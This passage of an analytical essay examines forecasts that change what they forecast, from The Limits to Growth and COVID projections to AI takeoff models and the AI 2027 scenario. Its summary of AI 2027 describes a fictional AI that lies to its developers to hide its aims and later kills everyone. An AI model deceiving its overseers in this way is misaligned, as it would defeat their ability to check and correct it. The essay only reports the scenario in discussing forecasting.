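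But the delay argument weakens as growth slows. World population grew by about 2 percent a year when the book appeared and now grows by less than 1 percent. At that pace, it grows by about a fifth during a twenty-year delay, an increase most institutions can survive.

### What later comparisons with data can show

In 2008 Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the model's 1972 runs: the standard run, a run with technology applied in every sector, and the stabilised world. The data lay close to the standard run and fitted the other two poorly.

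Herrington (2022) recalls returning to the question in 2020 to find out whether humanity had done better in recent decades or was still following business as usual. Her 2021 paper, *Update to Limits to Growth*, used a later version of World3 and added a run with doubled resources to the three kinds that Turner had examined. It also added measures of human welfare and ecological footprint. The doubled-resources and comprehensive-technology runs fitted most closely, ahead of business as usual, which had fitted best in Turner's comparison. The stabilised world fitted worst.

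Nebel and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust World3's parameters until its output matched the historical data as closely as possible, then ran the adjusted model into the future. It still overshot and collapsed, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than before the adjustment.

These results fall well short of vindicating the 1972 book, though newspapers have often treated them as a vindication. The modellers had fitted World3 to the years from 1900 to 1970, and in every run without deliberate restraint, growth continues for some decades after that. Simply extrapolating exponential growth would also have matched much of the data. The critics disputed what happens at the turning point, and in the standard run welfare stops rising only around 2020 and collapse begins around 2030.

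In both of Herrington's best-fitting runs, growth halts within a decade or so of her paper. The run with doubled resources then ends in collapse from pollution, while the run with comprehensive technology ends in a milder decline. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* explains that "collapse" here means later generations are significantly worse off, not that humanity dies out. If the data fit both runs about equally well, they cannot yet show which of these futures is coming. They can rule out the stabilised world, but that was already clear without a statistical test because governments had not halted growth in 1975.

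The recalibration also cannot test the objection that World3's structure leaves out the human response, because adjusting the model's parameters cannot add a government that tightens its laws as pollution rises. It can show that the old structure still collapses with better numbers. A sharp fall in world industrial output over the next ten or fifteen years, without a war or a pandemic to explain it, would be strong evidence for the modellers, while continued growth with falling pollution would be equally strong evidence against them. Peter Jones (2022), in *Limits to Growth at 50 Years*, judges that many of the original critiques remain justified, because several significant predictions did not come true, even though much of what was controversial in 1972 has since been accepted.

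### Foresight, prices or luck

If people do avert harms, how they do it affects what a forecaster can count on. Forecasters can rely on prices and ordinary habits, which keep working without any warning. They can't plan on luck, and foresight requires somebody to see the danger and somebody else to listen.

The critics were most clearly right about births, though foresight had little to do with most of the decline in fertility. Mahbub ul Haq, an economist at the World Bank, objected in December 1972 that fertility was already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data, and that the population growth rate would soon level off and then decline. Meadows and colleagues had written that world population might reach five, six and perhaps even seven billion before 2000. It reached six billion in 1999 and seven billion in 2011. China's government compelled couples to have fewer children,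 but in most countries families did so for their own reasons, which involved schooling, women's work, contraception and the survival of the children they already had.

Whales are a more mixed case. The 1972 book used whaling as a small model of the whole world. It said the industry had killed off the blue whales, moved on to fin whales and then to smaller species, and would end with the extinction of both whales and whalers. Both still exist. Governments protected the blue whale in the 1960s, when very few were left, and suspended commercial whaling from 1986. By then vegetable oils had taken most of the market for whale oil, so the suspension cost little. Late action and the substitute together saved the whales, and it is hard to say whether governments would have voted for the suspension if whale oil had still been valuable.

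Protecting the ozone layer is the best example of foresight. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it. The United States banned most sprays containing them in 1978. In 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, governments signed a treaty to limit the gases. Thirteen years from theory to treaty is quick by the standards of *The Limits to Growth*. Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, later pointed out that industry could have used bromine instead of chlorine in the same products. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, so there would have been a hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

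The delay argument has held up best for carbon dioxide. Emissions produce no local warning signs, and the gas stays in the atmosphere far longer than any government stays in power. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but yearly emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Randers, a co-author of the 1972 book, expects this to continue. In the Club of Rome's *Living within the limits*, he predicts a response that is "too little too late", with falling wellbeing and rising social tension towards 2050. Herrington is more hopeful. In an essay for Earth4All, she argues that people are able to change course and even yearn to. World3 cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what people will do.

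## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Randers and Herrington disagree about how people will act, which depends partly on what forecasters tell them. If a forecast of collapse frightens governments into preventing the collapse, it is hard to say whether the forecaster was right, because that depends on what kind of statement the forecast was.

### One sentence, three readings

On 1 June a town's reservoir holds 90 million litres. The town draws a million litres a day, and no rain is due. The water engineer tells the local paper, "The reservoir will be empty by September."

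She may mean this as a prediction, a statement of what will happen with all responses taken into account. She may mean it as a conditional projection, a statement of what would happen if stated conditions held, in this case if residents kept using a million litres a day. Or she may mean it as a warning, a conditional projection published so that people will act to stop its condition from holding.

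If residents read the paper and cut their use by a third from 1 July, about 19 million litres would be left on 1 September.

| If her sentence was a | then the water left on 1 September means that |
|---|---|
| Prediction | she was wrong |
| Conditional projection | nobody has tested it, because its condition failed |
| Warning | it worked, provided that people cut back because of it |

A conditional projection can be shown to be wrong even when people change something and its condition fails. A critic can put the town's actual water use into the engineer's calculation and see whether the answer is 19 million litres. If the reservoir turns out to hold 40 million, she misjudged the inflow, whichever of the three she meant. This check works for any model whose condition fails, including the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, but it tests only the mechanism. If the forecaster made no claim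 about how people would behave, the check cannot test one.

### The epidemic projection of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published an estimate of how many people the new coronavirus might kill (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*). They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. In their simulation, 81 percent of the population caught the virus, and about 0.9 percent of those infected died. In a population of about 65 million, that would be roughly 470,000 deaths. The full simulation, which followed people of different ages through households, schools and workplaces, gave 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

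These totals applied in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The researchers thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour even if no government told them to. But they introduced the famous number with the words "we would predict", which made it easy to mistake for what they expected to happen.

The report also projected that deaths would fall by about half if Britain isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept the over-70s apart from others. An online edition, *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, shows much lower totals for stricter policies. One row lists 94,000, 43,000 and 34,000 deaths beside the same 510,000.

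The report was also a warning, since it recommended the stricter policies. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home, and soon afterwards Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths in the United Kingdom were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Truth or Fiction (2020) examined the claim that he had "backtracked" and found reporting that his team had raised its estimate of how fast the virus spread. That change alone would have raised the projected death toll, but the new restrictions brought it down.

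The figure of 20,000 deaths was much closer to a prediction than the figure of 510,000, because the restrictions it assumed were already in force. It was also too low, as deaths in British hospitals passed 20,000 on 25 April, about a month later. Most critics who wanted to show that Ferguson had made a bad forecast cited the 510,000 figure, although the 20,000 figure was a better example.

Modellers can misuse an unmitigated projection as well. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* describes a later study in which modellers compared the deaths observed in Europe with those in a model run without interventions, and credited the difference to the measures taken. But if many people would have stayed at home anyway, as expected in the March report, some of those 3.1 million deaths would have been prevented without the measures, and the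 comparison cannot show how many.

### A high-end climate baseline

Climate researchers had a longer-running version of this problem with RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011 in which yearly carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that researchers picked it from the top of the range of baseline scenarios, at about the 90th percentile. Baseline scenarios assume no further effort to limit climate change.

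Many users then called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather (2019) pointed out in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that this label suggests a likely outcome. Readers forgot the condition that governments would do nothing more, and they also mistook an extreme case for a typical one. Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged colleagues in *Emissions* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) answered in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* that the scenario was neither problematic nor misleading.

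In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published in April 2026, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 to be implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions. President Trump announced that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", which treated RCP8.5 as a prediction rather than a scenario.

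Human response explains only part of the drop in projected warming. The new middle scenario leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues compare it with the average of the published baselines, about 3.5°C, and attribute the difference of roughly 0.7°C to policy and technology. The other 1.0°C comes from starting with an extreme baseline. They add that nobody can know the true baseline, because it describes a world that did not happen.

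Scenarios are easily mistaken for forecasts. In September 2026 Hausfather co-wrote a newspaper article that called the new scenarios "forecasts", and Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, objected to the word in *Fool Us Once* (2026). The distinction matters because a warning can discourage the people it is meant to motivate. According to E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say*, some experts feared that an unreasonably pessimistic baseline would make climate targets look further out of reach than they are.

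### Announcing a danger that people then reduce

A forecaster might try to avoid all this by predicting the response too. The difficulty is that the response depends on what she announces. Suppose that the more alarming her forecast, the harder people work to prevent a disaster, so that

true chance of disaster = 0.8 − 0.6 × announced chance

| Announced chance | True chance after people respond |
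|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

If nobody says anything alarming, the event has a 0.8 chance of happening. The forecaster doesn't change that chance by keeping her estimate private, but if she announces 0.8, people act and the chance falls to 0.32. This is a self-defeating forecast, because publishing it makes the event less likely. If she then corrects herself and announces 0.32, people relax and the chance rises to 0.61.

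In *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani recall that people once thought correct public forecasts might be impossible in social science, because people would react to each forecast and then to each revision of it. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, for a similar reason.

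But the forecaster in the example can still be right. If she announces 0.5, the true chance after everybody has reacted is also 0.5. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. She can find it by setting the announced chance equal to the true one, which gives 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5. She could also approach this value by repeatedly correcting her forecast, because each correction leaves her 0.6 times as far from 0.5 as before, on the opposite side.

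Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, proved that this is no accident of the numbers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the argument in a simple form:

1. Draw a square, with the announced chance from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the true chance from 0 to 1 up the side.
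2. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. On this line the announced and true chances are equal.
3. The response curve starts somewhere on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends somewhere on the right edge, on or below it.
4. If the curve is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A forecaster who announces that value will be right.

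The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole response curve, including how far people believe her. If the public in the example responds only half as strongly, the 0.6 becomes 0.3 and the correct announcement moves from 0.5 to about 0.62. A forecaster who still announces 0.5 will face a true chance of 0.65. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

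Accuracy may also be a poor aim. An accurate forecast of 0.5 leaves an even chance of disaster, whereas announcing certain disaster lowers the chance to 0.2, even though that forecast is badly wrong. A forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about her record has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice and stop believing her.

### Thresholds, and alarms that raise the risk

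Governments often do nothing until a risk looks serious and then act all at once. Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.8 if they do nothing and 0.2 if they act, and that they act only when the announced chance is above 0.5. An announcement of 0.5 or less leaves the true chance at 0.8, while a higher one lowers it to 0.2. The response curve jumps over the diagonal, where the announced and true chances are equal, so no single number is correct.

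*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomising the forecast can get round such a jump. In this example, the forecaster would toss a coin to decide whether to announce 0.50 or 0.51. Governments would then act half the time, and disaster would strike in about half the cases, as forecast. This may be good enough for thousands of small repeated forecasts, but it is little use for a single catastrophe, because whichever number she publishes will be badly wrong.

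*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) offers a better remedy, which is that the forecaster should publish a separate number for each possible action. It uses the example of an epidemic in which governments impose distancing once the forecast passes one half. The forecaster would say "0.8 if governments do nothing, 0.2 if they act", and both parts are true whatever governments decide. Only the part for the action governments actually take can be checked against what happens.

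This remedy works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it names. Suppose a forecast describes what will happen if the government does nothing. If it frightens people into staying at home, it will be wrong even if the government does nothing. Ferguson and colleagues therefore had to assume that there would be no spontaneous changes in behaviour, as well as no official measures.

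An alarming forecast can also raise the risk. Suppose two hostile countries mobilise their armies whenever the announced chance of war is above 0.5. The true chance is 0.7 if they mobilise and 0.2 if they don't. Announcing either 0.2 or 0.7 would be accurate, because each forecast leads the countries to act in the way that makes it true. Accuracy therefore can't show which forecast should be published. A forecast of powerful AI could be self-fulfilling in the same way if it set developers racing.

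Palacio-Vera attributes the difference between self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts to how people respond to one another. Drivers avoid a road they expect others to use, so a forecast of heavy traffic tends to prove wrong. A forecast of a bank run tends to come true because depositors withdraw their money when they expect others to do the same.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how the announced probability of a bank run affects the true probability. Under this formula, announcements of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct, but 0.6 is unstable. If a newspaper announces 0.7, the true probability becomes about 0.72, and repeated corrections move the forecast towards 0.9.

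They also ask what happens when somebody rewards the forecaster for accuracy. The usual reward is a proper scoring rule, under which she does best by reporting what she believes, as long as the forecast cannot affect the event. In their bank example, under a common rule that penalises the square of the error, the forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain, after which its true chance is about 95 percent. Her forecast slightly overstates the danger and causes most of it, but she scores better than if she had calmed everyone down.

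### Performative prediction

Computer scientists face this problem too, because software that predicts what people will do now often affects what they do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper works out how this affects machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data. Engineers usually retrain such a program when its data change. If the program is causing the change, each retraining may respond to the effects of the last one, as the forecaster did between 0.8 and 0.32.

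A model is performatively stable if it is the best available on the data that its own use produces. Under certain technical assumptions, repeated retraining leads to such a model when changes in the model affect the data weakly enough. The disaster example settles down for a similar reason, since each correction is smaller than the last. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of programs that learn continuously.

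A stable model can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stability to an echo chamber, because the data a stable model helps to create never contradict it. They also distinguish two ways to reduce a model's errors. Its owner can make it fit people's behaviour better, or use it to steer people towards more predictable behaviour.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors predict disease in order to prevent it. If a hospital treats every patient whom a program flags, and the treatment works, the records will show flagged patients doing well. If an engineer retrains the program on those records, it may underestimate the risk to similar patients. The public can likewise conclude that a disaster was never a threat when in fact somebody prevented it.

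This research applies only partly to forecasts of catastrophe, because its methods rely on many rounds of prediction and correction and on many individual cases. A forecast about the whole world gets few rounds, possibly only one.

### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in 2016 that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them, which he called sleepwalk bias. His examples included Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

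Schubert proposed two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. The second is that forecasters confuse predictions with warnings, often without noticing, so a statement meant to stir people to action is later treated as a prediction. He thought this happens because everyone knows that somebody will do something, so "disaster will follow if nobody acts" moves fewer listeners than "disaster will probably follow."

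Critics replied by citing disasters that people foresaw but failed to stop, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. They also disputed some of the supposed successes. The world avoided nuclear war partly because the Soviet Union fell apart, which hardly anyone had planned or foreseen. Thomas Malthus, often mocked for predicting famine, had said that unchecked population growth would outrun the food supply, and had listed the checks on it.

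The Y2K computer scare shows how hard it is to judge, even in one case, whether a forecast was wrong or people prevented what it predicted. Firms and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But countries such as Italy spent much less and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the danger was never real.

Schubert accepted that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but claimed that forecasters expect this more often than it happens, and that this is one reason to discount their pessimism. Examples can't settle whether he is right, because people remember the striking cases. A proper test would collect warnings before anyone knew how they turned out, record what response each forecaster assumed, and compare that with what people did. Without such a test, sleepwalk bias is a good reason to ask forecasters what response they assumed,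 but it can't be used to work out how much to lower their estimates.

### The Lucas critique and invented reactions

A modeller who wants to include people's responses will naturally look at how they responded in the past. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why this can fail. People adapt their habits to the policies they live under, so an equation fitted to behaviour under an old policy may break down under a new one. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, and Perdomo treats the problem of predictions that alter what they predict as central to it.

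The standard example is inflation. Suppose prices have usually risen by 2 percent a year, and unemployment has usually been 6 percent. In years when inflation unexpectedly reached 4 percent, firms' prices rose faster than wages, so they hired more people and unemployment fell to 5 percent. An economist fits a line to these data and advises the government to hold inflation at 4 percent permanently. This works at first, but then workers come to expect 4 percent inflation and demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to 6 percent with inflation twice as high as before. The line described the past correctly, but higher inflation reduced unemployment only when people didn't expect it.

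This strengthens the complaint that World3's rules for births and investment are based on a period of growth. It also weakens the case for the simple fix of adding a government to the model and fitting its behaviour to the clean-air laws of the 1970s, because that fix assumes later governments will treat a different danger in the same way.

Where there are no data to fit, the modeller has to invent a reaction function, and the output can then look more exact than it is. In the disaster example, the self-consistent forecast of 0.50 depends on the assumed strength of the response, 0.6. A strength of 0.2 would give a forecast of 0.67, and a strength of 1.0 would give 0.40. Three careful modellers who agreed about every physical fact could publish these three forecasts because they had assumed different response strengths, which none of them had measured.

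Leaving out the human response is still a guess about its strength, because it sets that strength to zero, which is probably the least likely value. But readers can see a zero and allow for it, whereas they can easily miss an invented figure deep inside a model. Van Vuuren and colleagues were open about such gaps. They gave their scenarios no probabilities because the necessary judgements were subjective and not widely shared. They also stated that every scenario assumes no damage from climate change, even though the damage would be greatest in the hottest ones.

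*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends that forecasters state which human response each of their estimates assumes, and suggests that this would explain some of the wide disagreement about the dangers of AI. For example, two hypothetical forecasters agree that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent if governments leave AI alone and 2 percent if they regulate it strictly. One thinks strict regulation is 90 percent likely, and the other thinks it is 25 percent likely. If asked for a single figure, they would answer about 6 percent and about 31 percent. They may then argue about the technology, even though they disagree only about what governments will do.

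## Which human decisions AI forecasts already include

Unless each forecast shows which decisions it includes, readers can't tell whether two forecasters disagree about technology or about governments. World3 calculates some decisions, such as family size. Meadows and colleagues set others by hand, such as cuts in pollution, and left politics out. AI forecasters also have to choose whether to calculate, set by hand, or leave out how much developers spend, how much research they let AI do, what they do about safety, whether governments regulate, and how the public reacts.

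### Thresholds that nobody reacts to

The simplest AI forecasts extend a trend in compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) in training by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Some laws now use thresholds like this to single out AI models. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP.

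The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the compute in each year's largest training run, which is the money spent on hardware, times the computing speed each dollar buys, times the length of the run. Spending grows about threefold a year, speed per dollar by a factor of 1.3 and length by 1.13. Together these multiply compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the past trend of 4.6.
2. Spread the year's other models out below the largest one, in the pattern that held from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for how many models use more than a tenth of the largest one's compute.
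3. Draw as many models from that spread as the trend in yearly releases implies, and count those above the line.

The forecasters decided how investors react to events in each scenario of this projection. In the conservative scenario, investors are disappointed by AI progress and stop increasing their spending once the hardware already under construction is finished, and 61 models exceed the threshold by 2030. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and pay for a trillion-dollar cluster, and 528 models exceed it. The median is 235. When the draft scenarios needed more electricity in 2030 than seemed available, Epoch AI lowered its figure for the cost of the largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. The MIT team made the same kind of adjustment in 1992, when it lowered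 World3's resource curve by hand.

The projection assumes that developers do not change their plans because of the threshold, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it leaves out this effect of regulation. The effect could be considerable. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP might stop just short of 10^26 to avoid the rules. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year, so halving the run would set the developer back five to fourteen months. Some companies would accept that delay. The Lucas critique applies here too, because the data on the spread of model sizes comes mostly from years when no law gave developers a reason to stay below a threshold.

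The main conclusion probably still holds. By 2030 a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be average in size, so a leading company could not stay below the threshold without falling far behind. The projection is also useful to regulators who want to know what would happen if they left the threshold unchanged, and one of its suggestions is to change it.

### From assumed spending to chosen spending

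Trend extrapolation leaves out the feedback loop at the centre of most takeoff forecasts. Tom Davidson built that loop into the Full Takeoff Model, which the foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2023. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware:

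effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. In a rough calculation with no help from AI, effective compute grows about threefold a year, so closing the gap takes eight years. The full model's additional bottlenecks raise this to twelve years, but having AI systems do part of the research lowers it to about five. When Davidson varied the uncertain inputs over many runs, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

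Crossing the gap takes four tenfold increases in effective compute. Suppose each increase takes two years, for a total of eight. If the loop makes research 50 percent faster after each increase, the four take 2, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 years instead, or 4.8 in total.

Spending in this model depends partly on automation, because automation enlarges the economy and a larger economy can pay for larger training runs. Davidson still had to assume how quickly people would choose to raise their investment. He left out the lag between developing and deploying a system, along with other delays, so the model doesn't include decisions to hold back a finished system. He used his judgment to allow for these delays in his personal forecast, which kept the median at three years but gave a 10% probability to takeoffs longer than twenty years.

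*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, calculates the level of investment within the model. Investment buys chips and research, which allow AI to do more tasks. This automation raises output, and part of that output goes back into investment. Each year, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment to maximize the present value of all consumption.

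Suppose chips that cost 10 units of goods this year will yield 12 next year, and the planner in *GATE* values next year's goods 5 percent less than this year's. The yield is worth 11.4 today, so the planner buys the chips. If a power shortage cuts the yield to 10, it is worth only 9.5, and the planner stops buying. World3's factory owners would reinvest the same share of output in both cases. *GATE* therefore includes the investment response that economists in 1972 criticized World3 for omitting.

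The basic version gives the planner perfect foresight. In an optional addition, investors are unsure how much compute will be needed for automation, and they revise their beliefs as results come in. This is a reaction function, and the uncertainty would tend to slow investment.

The planner is still a strange substitute for an industry. *GATE* uses a single decision-maker to avoid guessing how AI markets will be organised, so it leaves out races between developers. The planner also cares only about consumption, so a danger affects its decisions only if somebody enters it as lost consumption. *GATE* can optionally include side effects, but these are benefits, such as research that helps firms that did not pay for it. World3's pollution runs depended on harm that nobody pays for, which is harder to represent in any model built around investment.

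### "As fast as is technically feasible"

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model describes a feedback loop inside a leading AI company. AI systems write code and help choose experiments, so the company's algorithms improve faster. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which makes the next systems more capable. The forecasters set the growth of compute and human staff as inputs to the model. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

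In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a simpler way to estimate that date. It defines "uplift" as how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the estimated date is spring 2028.

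Two other methods, based on companies' revenue and on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence about the technology but not about what people will decide, because all three trends come from a period when the companies were pushing ahead with development, and all three methods would miss a decision to stop. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records an earlier revision, in April, when Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster progress on coding tasks, growing revenue and the views of researchers at AI companies, but gave no reasons that concerned governments or developers who might choose to wait.

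The August update also specified that the forecast dates now assume development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government slowing it down. The forecasters admitted that this had been unclear before. Their supporting documents had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed there would be none. The earlier medians therefore mixed predictions with conditional projections, and readers could not have separated the two. The blunter sentences in *The Limits to Growth* also mixed them, and the MIT team never corrected this as plainly.

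When a forecast depends on a stated condition, readers have to adjust it for the chance that the condition won't hold. If a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of the Automated Coder by mid-2028 at full speed, and a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that governments will delay it past that date, the reader's own estimate is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent.

The same team has shown that the model can include regulation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, also from August 2026, examines a rule requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable. The forecasters assumed that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them would. They also tested a rule that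 lets companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In the invented example above, a rule that froze the speed of research after the first tenfold step would increase the total time from 4.8 years to 6.

But the forecasters, rather than the model, choose the law and the year it starts, just as Meadows and colleagues chose seven policies for their stabilised run. According to the proposal, companies would respond, for instance by stockpiling training data before a pause or by making their models do badly on tests of research ability. The run's stated assumptions include a number for the spillover from safety research but none for these evasions.

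### Two endings and one decision

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story rather than a set of equations, and it contains far more human decisions than any of the models. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is ahead of a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. Many of the human reactions speed up AI development. China's leader, afraid of falling behind, brings the country's AI research under state control and gathers its chips in one place. The US Defense Department expands its contracts with OpenBrain. The public mostly notices late, although 10,000 people march against AI in Washington.

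In the summary of AI 2027, the turning point comes when OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying to them about research that might expose its real aims. The news leaks and causes an outcry, and OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials must choose between carrying on with the AI and going back to a weaker model. The evidence is alarming but not conclusive, China is a few months behind, and the people deciding would lose a lot of power by slowing down. If they carry on, the AI eventually kills everyone. If they slow down, outside researchers join the work, the company adopts a design whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives under the control of a small committee.

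AI 2027 treats the decision as exogenous and includes an ending for each choice. The disastrous ending was written first, and the other was added to show a more hopeful outcome. The story gives neither ending a probability, but it describes what would push the decision-makers each way, which World3 never did for any government. The reactions also draw on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. An exercise can show that a decision is natural for someone in that position, though players have no careers or fortunes at stake.

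So much detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has an 11 percent chance. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, Lifland explained that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specifics is valuable even if a particular one is unlikely. Readers often took the year in AI 2027's title as a firm prediction, and in November 2025 its authors added a note saying that they did not know when such AI would arrive. They had considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

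In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms objected that the scenario combines the leading developers into one company, with its rivals at least three months behind. He argued that several real companies are close together and that the race among them is a large part of the story. This matters a good deal for the slowdown ending, because one company with a clear lead can decide to wait. If four companies must all agree to wait, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all four do is about 6 percent.

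By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI had progressed by August 2026 at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed. The forecasts about people were less accurate. China had apparently not merged its AI projects under the state, and the largest error among the quantities the project tracked was in how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The forecasters suspected that they had picked a poor survey to measure this. If the survey is right, though, the public reacted less than they had expected, whereas sleepwalk bias would have made them expect too little reaction.

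In the discussion below the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a contributor who writes as one of the forecasters suggested leaving public awareness out of the comparison, on the grounds that the speed of AI progress does not depend on who has noticed it. That is reasonable for a forecast that assumes AI development continues at full speed. But a prediction of what will happen repeats the mistake of *The Limits to Growth* (1972) if it leaves out public awareness, because voters who notice a danger can press legislators to act on it.

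The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), separates the forecast from the policy response more clearly. It describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything, would arrive in 2030 without decisive government action, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the group puts the chance of something like this plan happening at 5 to 20 percent. That estimate may be of unusual interest to the group, since Vice President Vance read its earlier scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

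### Policy left to the reader, or to the respondent

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves out British government policy so that officials can test their own policies against it. It includes other countries' choices, because global cooperation is one of the six uncertainties used to build its five scenarios. The others are the capability of AI, who has access to it, its security, how widely people use it, and its effect on jobs.

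Two of the scenarios assume the same level of AI capability but differ in how firms, workers and governments respond. In both, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In "Augmented Growth", countries agree on standards, labour markets adapt, and people keep a role in most work. In "Transformation Economy", firms remove people from most tasks, and most of the profits go overseas. In the fastest scenario, "Take-Off", competition makes safety a lower priority.

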